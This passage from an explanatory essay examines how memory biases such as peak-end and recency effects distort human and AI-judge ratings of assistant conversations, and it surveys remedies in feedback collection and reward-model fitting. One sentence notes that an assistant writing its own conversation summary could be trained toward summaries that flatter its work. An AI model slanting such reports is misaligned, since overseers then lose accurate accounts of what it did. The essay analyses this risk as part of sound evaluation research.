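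Developers also have to weigh satisfaction against other goals. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day live test in which a newly trained customer-support agent handled 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. Customers' average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45, even though conversations contained about 48% fewer messages. Duration neglect would help explain why satisfaction didn't rise when conversations were about half as long, but the two systems also gave different answers, so the test can't separate the effects of length and quality.

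## Corrections in how feedback is collected

Developers can limit the influence of memory by changing when people rate an assistant and what they can see while rating. In laboratory experiments with sounds and pain, people who rated an experience as it unfolded gave less weight afterwards to how it had changed over time. No published study appears to have shown that such changes reduce memory bias in ratings of a current assistant, and most of them can introduce new errors.

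### Rating each reply as it appears

A rater who judges each reply when it appears doesn't have to remember the rest of the conversation. The developer can then average the ratings, giving each turn whatever weight seems right. Rating each reply may also change the overall judgement the rater gives at the end.

Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, played 54 students an annoying alarm-like sound. Each version stepped through the same volumes in a different order. After each one, the students rated how annoying it had been overall, from 0 to 100. Some also moved a pointer throughout to show how annoyed they were. Everyone heard each version both with and without silent pauses.

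| Condition | Sound louder towards the end | Sound quieter towards the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated only afterwards | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| Also rated throughout | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |
| No pauses | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Pauses | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |

A listener who averaged would have rated every version the same, so the gap in ratings shows how much the order mattered. Rating throughout reduced the gap by a third, and pauses halved it. Both effects appeared again when 120 students watched the changing value of a simulated share portfolio.

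Ariely and Zauberman also describe an earlier pain experiment by Ariely with a similar result. A vice squeezed the fingers of 40 volunteers, and the gap between their ratings of rising and falling pain was nearly two-thirds smaller when they also rated the pain throughout. But rating throughout also reduced the effect of the pain's length on their ratings, so turn-level ratings might make duration neglect worse.

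Fredrickson and Kahneman concluded that momentary ratings made little difference. Students who moved a slider during the film clips evaluated them much like students who didn't, with correlations of 0.81 for the pleasant clips and 0.86 for the aversive ones. However, the two groups were in separate studies. In one, students scored their own feelings after each clip, and in the other they ranked the clips at the end by how most people would feel. The content of each clip also changed little from start to finish, so there was less of a trend for the slider to weaken. The experiments with sound and pain are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the momentary ratings.

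Schäfer and colleagues had listeners use a slider throughout, citing Fredrickson and Kahneman's finding as an important justification. If the slider itself pushes people towards averaging, it may partly explain why their listeners mostly averaged.

Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors seem to contradict this, since they showed a recency effect only when they judged the evidence piece by piece. The difference may be that the jurors were asked for a new verdict on the whole case each time, whereas the listeners rated only the sound at that moment. If so, a developer should ask "How good was this reply?" rather than "How is the conversation going?" This is a guess, and the change wouldn't remove the bias completely. The crowdworkers in Smith and colleagues' study judged single replies, and their ratings of later replies still predicted their final scores best.

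Recruited users will answer such questions. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* uses 6,474 replies that 90 people scored from 1 to 5 in their own conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. It tests how well a program can predict those scores, not whether giving them changes what people later think of the conversation. Constant questions would annoy ordinary users. Turn-level ratings also undervalue replies whose benefits come later, such as the clarifying questions that concerned Lang and colleagues.

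### Dividing a long session

Ariely and Zauberman explain the effect of pauses by proposing that people keep one overall impression of each finished part and then average those impressions. Suppose people judge any undivided stretch by the midpoint between its average and its last moment. Six moments that rise from 4 to 9, or fall from 9 to 4, then get these scores:

| Division | Rising | Falling |
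|---|---|---|
| One piece | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| Three pairs | 6.75 | 6.25 |
| Six single moments | 6.50 | 6.50 |

A developer could divide a coding session by asking for a rating after each task or every ten turns. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports that people weighted the parts of an experience more equally when it was divided more, but that breaks at high or low points changed their overall evaluation.

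The midpoint rule shows how this could happen. Four replies worth 5, 8, 2 and 5 score 5 when rated as one piece. A break after the 8 raises the score to 5.75, and a break after the 2 lowers it to 4.25. A developer who asked for a rating whenever the user wrote "thanks" would keep putting breaks after good replies. Asking at fixed intervals avoids this, though it sometimes splits a task in half.

### Combining turn and conversation ratings

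Rating every turn can miss faults that appear only across several replies, particularly if the rater sees one reply at a time. An anecdote may be charming once but tiresome the fourth time, and two replies that are each sensible may contradict each other.

Smith and colleagues compared several ways of detecting differences between chatbots. In one, crowdworkers chose between two models' replies at every turn of a live chat. In another, they read two finished conversations, in which each model had talked to itself, and made one choice. The researchers also mixed the two kinds of judgement, using one of the first for every five of the second. These are the rates at which the version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters won when workers said which they would prefer in a long conversation:

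| Opponent | Reply by reply | Whole conversations | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shorter replies allowed | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 55% | 54% |
| Same size, no training on dialogue datasets | 93% | 66% | 69% |

Smith and colleagues expected this version to be better than its opponents, so they took a higher figure as a sign of a more sensitive method. Choosing reply by reply worked best against the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Reading whole conversations worked better when the difference was subtle or only appeared over several turns, such as a habit of giving short answers. The mixture was a compromise and never beat both of the methods it combined.

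With suitable weights, combining scores for single replies with a final score for the conversation distinguished the models a little faster than the final scores alone and much faster than the reply scores alone. Collecting both took about 4.4 hours per model, so the extra work was modest.

Smith and colleagues measured only how well each method distinguished the models, so their results don't show that mixed ratings reduce memory bias. A developer would do better to store reply ratings and conversation ratings separately than to average them immediately. If every reply scores well but the conversation scores badly, the assistant may have repeated itself, or the rater may have remembered one bad moment. Reading the transcript can help the developer tell which happened.

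### Showing the conversation again

Rereading the transcript before the final rating should reduce forgetting. Fredrickson and Kahneman recommend reminders of particular moments, such as a video of the experience, to help people partly relive it. They did not test whether such reminders would weaken the effects they had found.

The main drawback is the time rereading takes. At 250 words a minute, forty replies of 200 words each take 32 minutes. Most users would skim, and they might read only the ending if the transcript opened at the latest message, so it should open at the first turn.

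A summary is quicker to read, but someone has to choose what goes into it. Suppose an assistant introduces a spreadsheet error in turn 2 and repairs it in turn 12. "The assistant fixed an error in the spreadsheet" is accurate but omits that the assistant caused the error. A summary that listed every fault could instead make the rating too low, since Mendonça and colleagues' annotators mostly lowered their ratings after seeing such a list.

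Language models may also leave out the same parts that people forget. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) warns that AI judges can lose track of the middle of a conversation that is too long for them to take in at once. Newer models may be less prone to this. If the assistant wrote the summary, training on the resulting ratings would also favour summaries that made its work look good.

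A safer shortcut is to list the user's requests word for word and in order, each linked to its reply. Another is to show every fifth exchange in full, which might miss the most important one but wouldn't consistently favour the ending or the most dramatic moment.

### Changing the request

Users choose when to click thumbs up or down, so their ratings may cluster at striking moments or at the end of a conversation. Developers can instead request ratings after randomly chosen replies, so that an ordinary reply in the middle is as likely to be selected as the last one. If each reply has a one-in-twenty chance, a conversation with forty replies will produce two requests on average. Users can still ignore these requests, perhaps more often when they are annoyed, so developers should record which ones go unanswered.

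Random requests for ratings will also miss most rare disasters. If one reply in 10,000 deletes a file and developers request ratings for one reply in 20, only one reply in 200,000 will both delete a file and trigger a request. Developers should therefore keep the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but store those ratings separately from the requested ones.

More specific questions could also help. When Scharbert and colleagues asked people to estimate their average answer, the happiest and last moments had no reliable effect on their estimates. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that asking about someone's meetings and phone calls would divide up the day more than asking how it went. A developer could similarly ask whether the final file worked and how often the user had to correct the assistant. Faults that nobody thought to ask about could go unrecorded, so one general question should remain.

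Randomising the order of two replies stops position from consistently favouring one model. Position still affects each choice, but for human raters the remaining distortion is probably small. With the position advantage of 0.12 suggested by Wang and colleagues' data, a true gap of 1 in Bradley-Terry score would appear as 0.997 after averaging over both orders. Annotators who judge many items should each get a different sequence. Otherwise they may all share the same error, as Mathur and colleagues' translation scorers did.

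Ghafouri and colleagues recommend measuring annotators' consistency by repeating some items, rewording some, and changing the order of others. They suggest doing this for a small subset, since checking everything would be expensive. Screening annotators beforehand would probably not help much, because their demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. It is still unclear whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

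Collecting two ratings of the same reply can't reveal a bias that affects both equally. To detect the influence of earlier replies, a developer could also randomize which reply comes just before the repeated one.

Asking users for a second rating after the outcome is known corrects for missing information more than for memory. Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to show how much that information can matter. The request for a second rating should show the original exchange and ask what happened, and the first rating should stay in the records. Some users will still rate good advice poorly because they had bad luck, and users with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

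### AI judges that read everything

A language model can read a whole transcript shortly before scoring it, instead of relying on a week-old memory. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score every reply in conversations with simulated users. The judge then read the full transcript and decided whether the assistant had helped the user reach a stated goal.

Gong and colleagues combined the reply scores using explicit turn weights. In their main setting, the first two replies count for 10% each and the others share the remaining 80%. Over ten turns, this weights all replies equally. Over five turns, each of the last three replies counts for about 27%, which favours later turns, although the researchers justify their scheme by saying that early turns disproportionately shape people's impressions. Still, anyone can see and change these weights, unlike a human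 rater's.

AI judges also have order effects, which vary greatly between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders and measured how far their choices departed from an even split between positions. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred whichever answer came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position.

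An even split between first and second answers can hide unstable judgements, because changes towards one may cancel changes towards the other. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests replies containing advertisements, measured how often a judge's verdict changed when the two replies swapped places. Verdicts changed 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24.4% of the time for the most stable judge.

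Human judges may be less influenced by the order of replies than AI judges are. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers multi-turn spoken conversations, found minimal position preference among human judges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the reply at the top by 4.74%. AI judges also preferred longer replies more strongly than people did.

A common remedy for position bias is to show an AI judge both orders and average the results. This cancels the advantage of a position, but it can make real differences in quality look smaller. Suppose reply A is better by 1 point in Bradley-Terry score, and coming second adds 2 points. A wins 95% of the time in second place and 27% in first place. The average is 61%, which implies a gap of only 0.45 points. *OSCAR* (2026) found in real data that, after averaging over both orders, Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to quality was only 54% of the value obtained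 by adjusting for position.

The order in which scoring instructions list the possible scores can also affect ratings, so *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in every position. The judge also shouldn't see the user's ratings before scoring, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

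None of these checks shows whether a judge overlooks the middle of a conversation, but the task in *RankJudge* (2026) could help test this. A judge compares two conversations, one with a single flawed reply, and has to name the round where the flaw occurs. Moving the same flaw from round to round would show whether its position affects the judge's accuracy.

Several judges in these studies are small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do better. But even a judge with no order effects would lack information about how much a mistake mattered to a particular user. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, general-purpose AI judges' scores correlated with users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. Giving a judge a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences raised the correlation to 0.36. For now, AI judges seem more useful for finding conversations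 that people should review than for replacing human raters.

### A proposed protocol and a test

The following protocol is a proposal that combines the more promising remedies. Nobody appears to have tested the combination.

1. During a conversation, each reply has a one-in-twenty chance of triggering the question "How useful was this reply?", with answers from 1 to 7.
2. After ten minutes without a new message, the user sees the transcript, opened at the first turn, with a list of their own requests beside it. They then rate how well the assistant helped over the whole conversation, also from 1 to 7.
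3. A week later, a random sample of users see the transcript again, report what came of the advice, and give a second overall rating.
4. The developer stores each kind of rating separately, and records which requests users ignored and how far they scrolled.

A randomised experiment could test the first two steps. Participants would make four unrelated requests and receive prepared replies, one of them poor. A computer would randomly assign each participant to one of eight groups, which would differ in whether the request with the poor reply came first or last, whether participants answered questions about individual replies, and whether they saw the transcript before giving the final rating. Because the sessions are short, participants asked about individual replies would answer questions about only two of the four, chosen at random.

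The experimenters would measure the order gap, which is the average final rating when the poor reply comes first minus the average when it comes last. They would compare this gap with and without the transcript, and with and without the questions about single replies. The second comparison would help determine whether judging along the way weakens order effects, as it did for the listeners, or creates them, as it seemed to for the mock jurors.

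In Følstad and colleagues' banking experiment, the gap was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If showing the transcript halved a gap of that size, the experiment would need about 1,130 participants (roughly 140 per group) for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the transcript removed the gap entirely, about 280 participants in total would be enough.

The gap might also shrink because tired participants stopped paying attention and gave everything a similar score. To check this, the experimenters could show other participants four good replies under each condition and see whether their ratings remained clearly higher. They should also count how many people quit before the final rating, since a long transcript may make busy participants quit and leave only the patient ones in the data.

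## Corrections in how the reward model is fitted

Developers who have already collected ratings can no longer show raters the transcript, but they can still change the formula that links ratings to the reward model's scores so that it accounts for uneven turn weights, missing clicks or strict raters. Researchers have tried such changes on simulated robots, streamed video and multiple-choice questions, but no published study appears to have used one to remove a memory bias from ratings of an assistant. Better fitting also can't distinguish a rater with a biased memory from an unbiased rater with different values, because both can give the same ratings.

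### Learning the weights from the ratings

The standard method gives every moment of a clip equal weight. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) cites the peak-end rule as a reason to question this weighting. The researchers looped their videos and set no time limit, hoping that repeated viewing would weaken the effect.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the formula instead. They cite Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments, and let some moments count more than others:

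S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

S is the score of a clip, r is the reward for each step and w is that step's importance weight. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, as usual. A neural network learns both the rewards and the weights from people's choices. The reward for a step can depend on everything up to that step, while its weight can depend on the whole clip. This suits the peak-end rule, since nobody can tell which moment was the peak until the clip is over. The weights add up to 1, as they do in Fredrickson and Kahneman's model of retrospective ratings.

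Kim and colleagues compared clips of simulated robots themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 choices per task. They fitted three kinds of reward model to these choices and trained robots on each. The last column shows how the robots did when trained on the reward that came with the benchmark:

| Tasks | Equal weights, current step only | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
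|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain was largest in the mazes. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the importance weights rose sharply at critical events, such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping over.

### Training without the weights

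Kim and colleagues train the robot on only the step rewards and drop the weights, which could remove a memory bias. Suppose raters give the last turn of a six-turn conversation half the weight and each other turn a tenth. If the fitted weights captured that habit and the fitted rewards captured only quality, an assistant trained on the rewards would gain as much from improving turn 3 as from improving turn 6.

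The experiments don't show that the model separates the two in this way. A robot that flips over can't reach the goal, so a careful rater with a perfect memory would also give that moment extra weight. The reward for a step also depends on what came before it, so the network can give a late step a higher reward instead of a higher weight, and the bias would then remain when the weights are dropped.

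One of the paper's results also suggests that the gains have another source. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with choices made by a program that added up the benchmark's rewards, weighting every step equally. Preference Transformer still did well, although there was no uneven weighting to remove. Kim and colleagues think its use of history produces rewards that are easier to learn from.

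Some later methods move further away from correcting the bias. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) gives more credit to the states a rater probably paid attention to, and *PrefMMT* (2024) builds the importance weights into the step rewards. Both may help a robot learn from fewer choices, but they would also pass the rater's uneven attention on to the robot. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives each reward an uncertainty as well as an average, so that wrong labels do less damage. This helps more with scattered errors than with a habit most raters share.

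Reward models can also have trouble with long recordings. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a simpler reward model tracked a hopping robot's jumps, landings and falls better than Preference Transformer. Preference Transformer couldn't score all 1,000 steps at once, so the researchers cut the recording into five pieces, and the model's rewards then rose and fell every 200 steps. A reward model fitted to short chats might have similar trouble with a long coding session.

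Raters may also give an ending extra weight because they are thinking about what comes next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the value of a clip's first and last states affected people's choices even after allowing for the rewards in between. This is sensible, because a robot that stops next to the goal is better placed than one that stops far away. *STAIR* (2025) found that people preferred clips from later in a robot's task, when the robot may also have been closer to finishing. Similarly, a conversation that ends with one small bug left to fix is more promising than one that ends in confusion. A correction that attributed all of the ending's extra weight to forgetting would discard this information.

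### Memory formulas in video and search

Engineers who measure video quality have long had to combine many momentary scores into one overall score, which they call temporal pooling. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications standards, has a standard for this called P.1203. *Parametric bitstream-based quality assessment of progressive download and adaptive audiovisual streaming services* (2017) describes its model, which estimates picture and sound quality for every second of a stream, then combines these estimates with any loading delays and interruptions into one score from 1 to 5. This score represents "remembered quality" for sessions of 30 seconds to 5 minutes.

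The ITU based the model on 30 experiments in which viewers rated 1,064 clips. Its scores correlate with viewers' ratings at 0.81 to 0.89, depending on how much of the stream it has access to. These figures are slightly inflated because the ITU fitted the final version to the same experiments. According to *ITU-T Standardized Bitstream-based Video Quality Models* (Robitza, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues, 2020), most other video models don't account for changes in quality over time.

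*3D Video Quality Assessment* (2018) uses a simpler pooling formula that contains both a recency effect and extra weight on the worst moments. Applied to the turns of a conversation, it would be:

overall badness = [(1/n) × Σ dᵢᵖ × exp((i − n)/τ)]^(1/p)

Here dᵢ is the badness of turn i and n is the number of turns. A smaller τ makes early turns fade faster, and a larger p gives more weight to the worst turn. The fading works as in the running average, with a = exp(−1/τ). Suppose one turn out of five has a badness of 8 and the others 0. A plain average is 1.6 wherever the bad turn comes. With τ = 2 and p = 2, the formula gives 1.3 if the bad turn comes first, 2.2 if third and 3.6 if last.

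Learning such weights from data isn't obviously better than choosing them by hand. In *Quality Assessment of In-the-Wild Videos* (2019), a model with hand-designed weights that imitate viewers' memory predicted ratings better than two models with learned weights. But the best setting implied a memory effect lasting only about a second, far shorter than a forty-turn conversation.

Search researchers have made a similar change. Older measures of a search session gave later queries less weight, on the assumption that users give them less attention. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) adds the recency effect that earlier studies of search sessions had found. It reports that the effect's influence varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task, and recommends different settings for different kinds of search. One set of turn weights is therefore unlikely to suit both a quick factual question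 and a long debugging session.

All of these formulas predict what people will remember, which suits a streaming company that wants to know whether viewers will be satisfied afterwards. A developer correcting for memory already has the remembered judgements and needs to estimate the quality of each turn from them. The developer could assume a set of memory weights, find the turn scores that best explain the ratings under those weights, and train the assistant on the unweighted average of those scores.

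This correction would do harm if the assumed weights were wrong. Suppose raters weight four turns equally, but the developer assumes that the last turn counts for half and the others for a sixth each. To match the ratings, the reward model would have to score a good last turn at half its true value and a good earlier turn at one and a half times its true value. Training would then favour each earlier turn over the last by three to one, although the raters had no bias.

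### Giving suspicious choices less influence

Another approach leaves the turn weights alone and reduces the influence of individual choices that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

They call β the rationality parameter. (It is unrelated to the β that measured how hard training pushes towards high scores.) At 1, the formula is the usual one. Near 0, it treats the choice as almost a coin toss, so the choice barely affects the scores. Horter and colleagues set β separately for each choice:

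β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. The larger experiment used a k of 30 and a θ of 0.4, so a choice with a D of 0.3 got a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 got a β of 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit biased answers. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one. All the raters were simulated, and they preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

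On CogBias, a small language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. On BRU, which had only 21 questions, it answered correctly about 10% of the time after training with the fixed β and 49.2% with the adjusted β. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

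How well the method works depends on the judge's accuracy. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias in CogBias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four types where it was less than 55% accurate.

The eight biases in BRU include the gambler's fallacy, the sunk cost fallacy and anchoring on a first number, but none concerns memory. The questions and answers in both datasets are short, so neither dataset tests what happens when a rater has forgotten part of a long conversation.

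Memory bias would also be harder for a judge to recognise than a gambler's fallacy, which is a mistake in the answer itself, because preferring a conversation with a strong ending may be reasonable. In the earlier example, peak-end raters chose conversation B over conversation A 88 times out of 100, mainly because of B's impressive moments. If the judge gave every choice of B a β of 0.1 and every choice of A a β of 1, the reward model would score A higher by about 0.5. If the judge raised the β for choices of B to 0.2, the reward model would score B higher by about 0.75. The judge couldn't tell from the choices alone which setting is right.

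Distrusting all ratings given from memory equally would not help either. If one reply wins 73% of its comparisons with another, setting β to 0.5 instead of 1 for every comparison doubles the fitted gap between their scores from 1 to 2, but the same reply still scores higher. Consistent with this, Horter and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared when they let β depend on whether the question invited bias and not on whether the chosen answer showed it.

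### Missing clicks and strict raters

Thumbs data need a different correction, because the main problem is which users click. Statisticians often weight each response by 1 divided by the probability of responding. With the invented click rates from the discussion of thumbs, a click would count as 20 replies for a striking success (5% click rate), 200 for an ordinary reply (0.5%) and about 17 for a striking failure (6%). The approval rate would rise from 70% to the true 95%, but the 100 clicks would be only about as informative as 55 equally weighted ones.

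The probability of clicking depends on the user's opinion, which the developer doesn't know unless the user clicks. In the other invented example, a reply pleased nine people in ten but had only 43% approval among those who clicked. A developer who estimated the click rate from the text of the reply would give every click on it the same weight and still find 43%. To recover the true 90%, the developer would need separate click rates for pleased and annoyed users. The developer could roughly estimate these rates by requesting ratings after randomly chosen replies, if most people answered, but no weighting can represent people who never click.

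Some raters are also stricter than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, allow for this with a model in which each rating is a sum:

rating = overall average + quality of the conversation + leniency of the rater + random error

In one study, 124 crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated 18 qualities such as accuracy and rapport. With the leniency term, the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, where 1 would mean that ratings depended only on the conversation. When ratings from about five raters were averaged, reliability ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. Without the leniency term, reliability was estimated at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities.

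Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness had hidden the signal. This is doubtful, because their reliability formula with the leniency term still counts those differences as noise. The two calculations should therefore give similar answers, and the zeros may come from a fault in the fitting. Their advice to average several raters doesn't depend on this.

Adding a term for each rater's leniency would make thumbs and scores from different people easier to compare. It wouldn't help with choices between two replies, because the rater's leniency affects both equally and cancels out. Nor could it remove a memory bias that raters share, because the model would fit that bias as part of the conversation's quality. Fitting separate weights on conversation turns for each rater would show which raters rely most on endings, but not whose weights are right.

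### One set of ratings, two explanations

Every method so far has to separate how good a turn was from how much it counted, and an overall rating reflects only the two multiplied together. Suppose a user gives a two-turn conversation an overall score of 4, and the first reply contributed 1 point and the last reply 3. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | First reply: weight × quality | Last reply: weight × quality | Overall score |
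|---|---|---|---|
| The replies were equally good, but the user overweights endings | 1/4 × 4 | 3/4 × 4 | 4 |
| The user weights turns equally, but the last reply was better | 1/2 × 2 | 1/2 × 6 | 4 |

The developer should correct the rating if the first explanation is right, but the same correction would hide a real difference in quality if the second is right. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Different values of the unknowns predict exactly the same data, so more ratings of the same kind can't solve it.

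Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into what a person wants and how they turn those wants into actions. Any behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they did. It fits equally well with a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite, or with someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd explanations are about as simple as any other, so some assumption about people has to come from outside the data.

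Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how well a computer could infer what simulated agents wanted by learning their biases, such as short-sightedness, instead of assuming them. The computer needed either some tasks where the agent's goals were given or the assumption that the agent was close to rational. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but it required an approximate planning method that reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. They recommended combining learning with what is already known about human biases.

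### Data that can separate them

An experiment that randomises the order of unrelated tasks can supply the missing information about turn weights, because only position can then explain a difference in a reply's effect on the overall rating. In Følstad and colleagues' banking experiment, the losses of trust after an early, middle and late failure imply weights of about 22%, 35% and 44% for the three tasks, if overall trust is a weighted sum. Differences in reply quality can't explain the unequal losses, because the failure was the same each time.

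Momentary ratings provide the information more directly. If the user in the table had given both replies a 4 as they appeared, that would fit the first explanation but not the second. The developer could collect both kinds of rating from a few thousand conversations, estimate the turn weights, and use them to interpret a much larger set of overall ratings. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same general strategy of measuring bias against a reference set and applying the estimate to new feedback. The developer's correction works only if the momentary ratings are accurate and collecting them doesn't change the overall rating, and neither is certain.

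Once the developer knows the weights, they have to decide what to replace them with. Equal weights would be wrong when one answer is dangerous, as in the prescription example. A better choice would be the weights that raters use when they score a conversation with the full transcript in front of them. The developer would use the memory weights to estimate the quality of each turn, and the rereading weights to combine the turns into a score for training. If the two sets of weights were the same, no correction would be needed.
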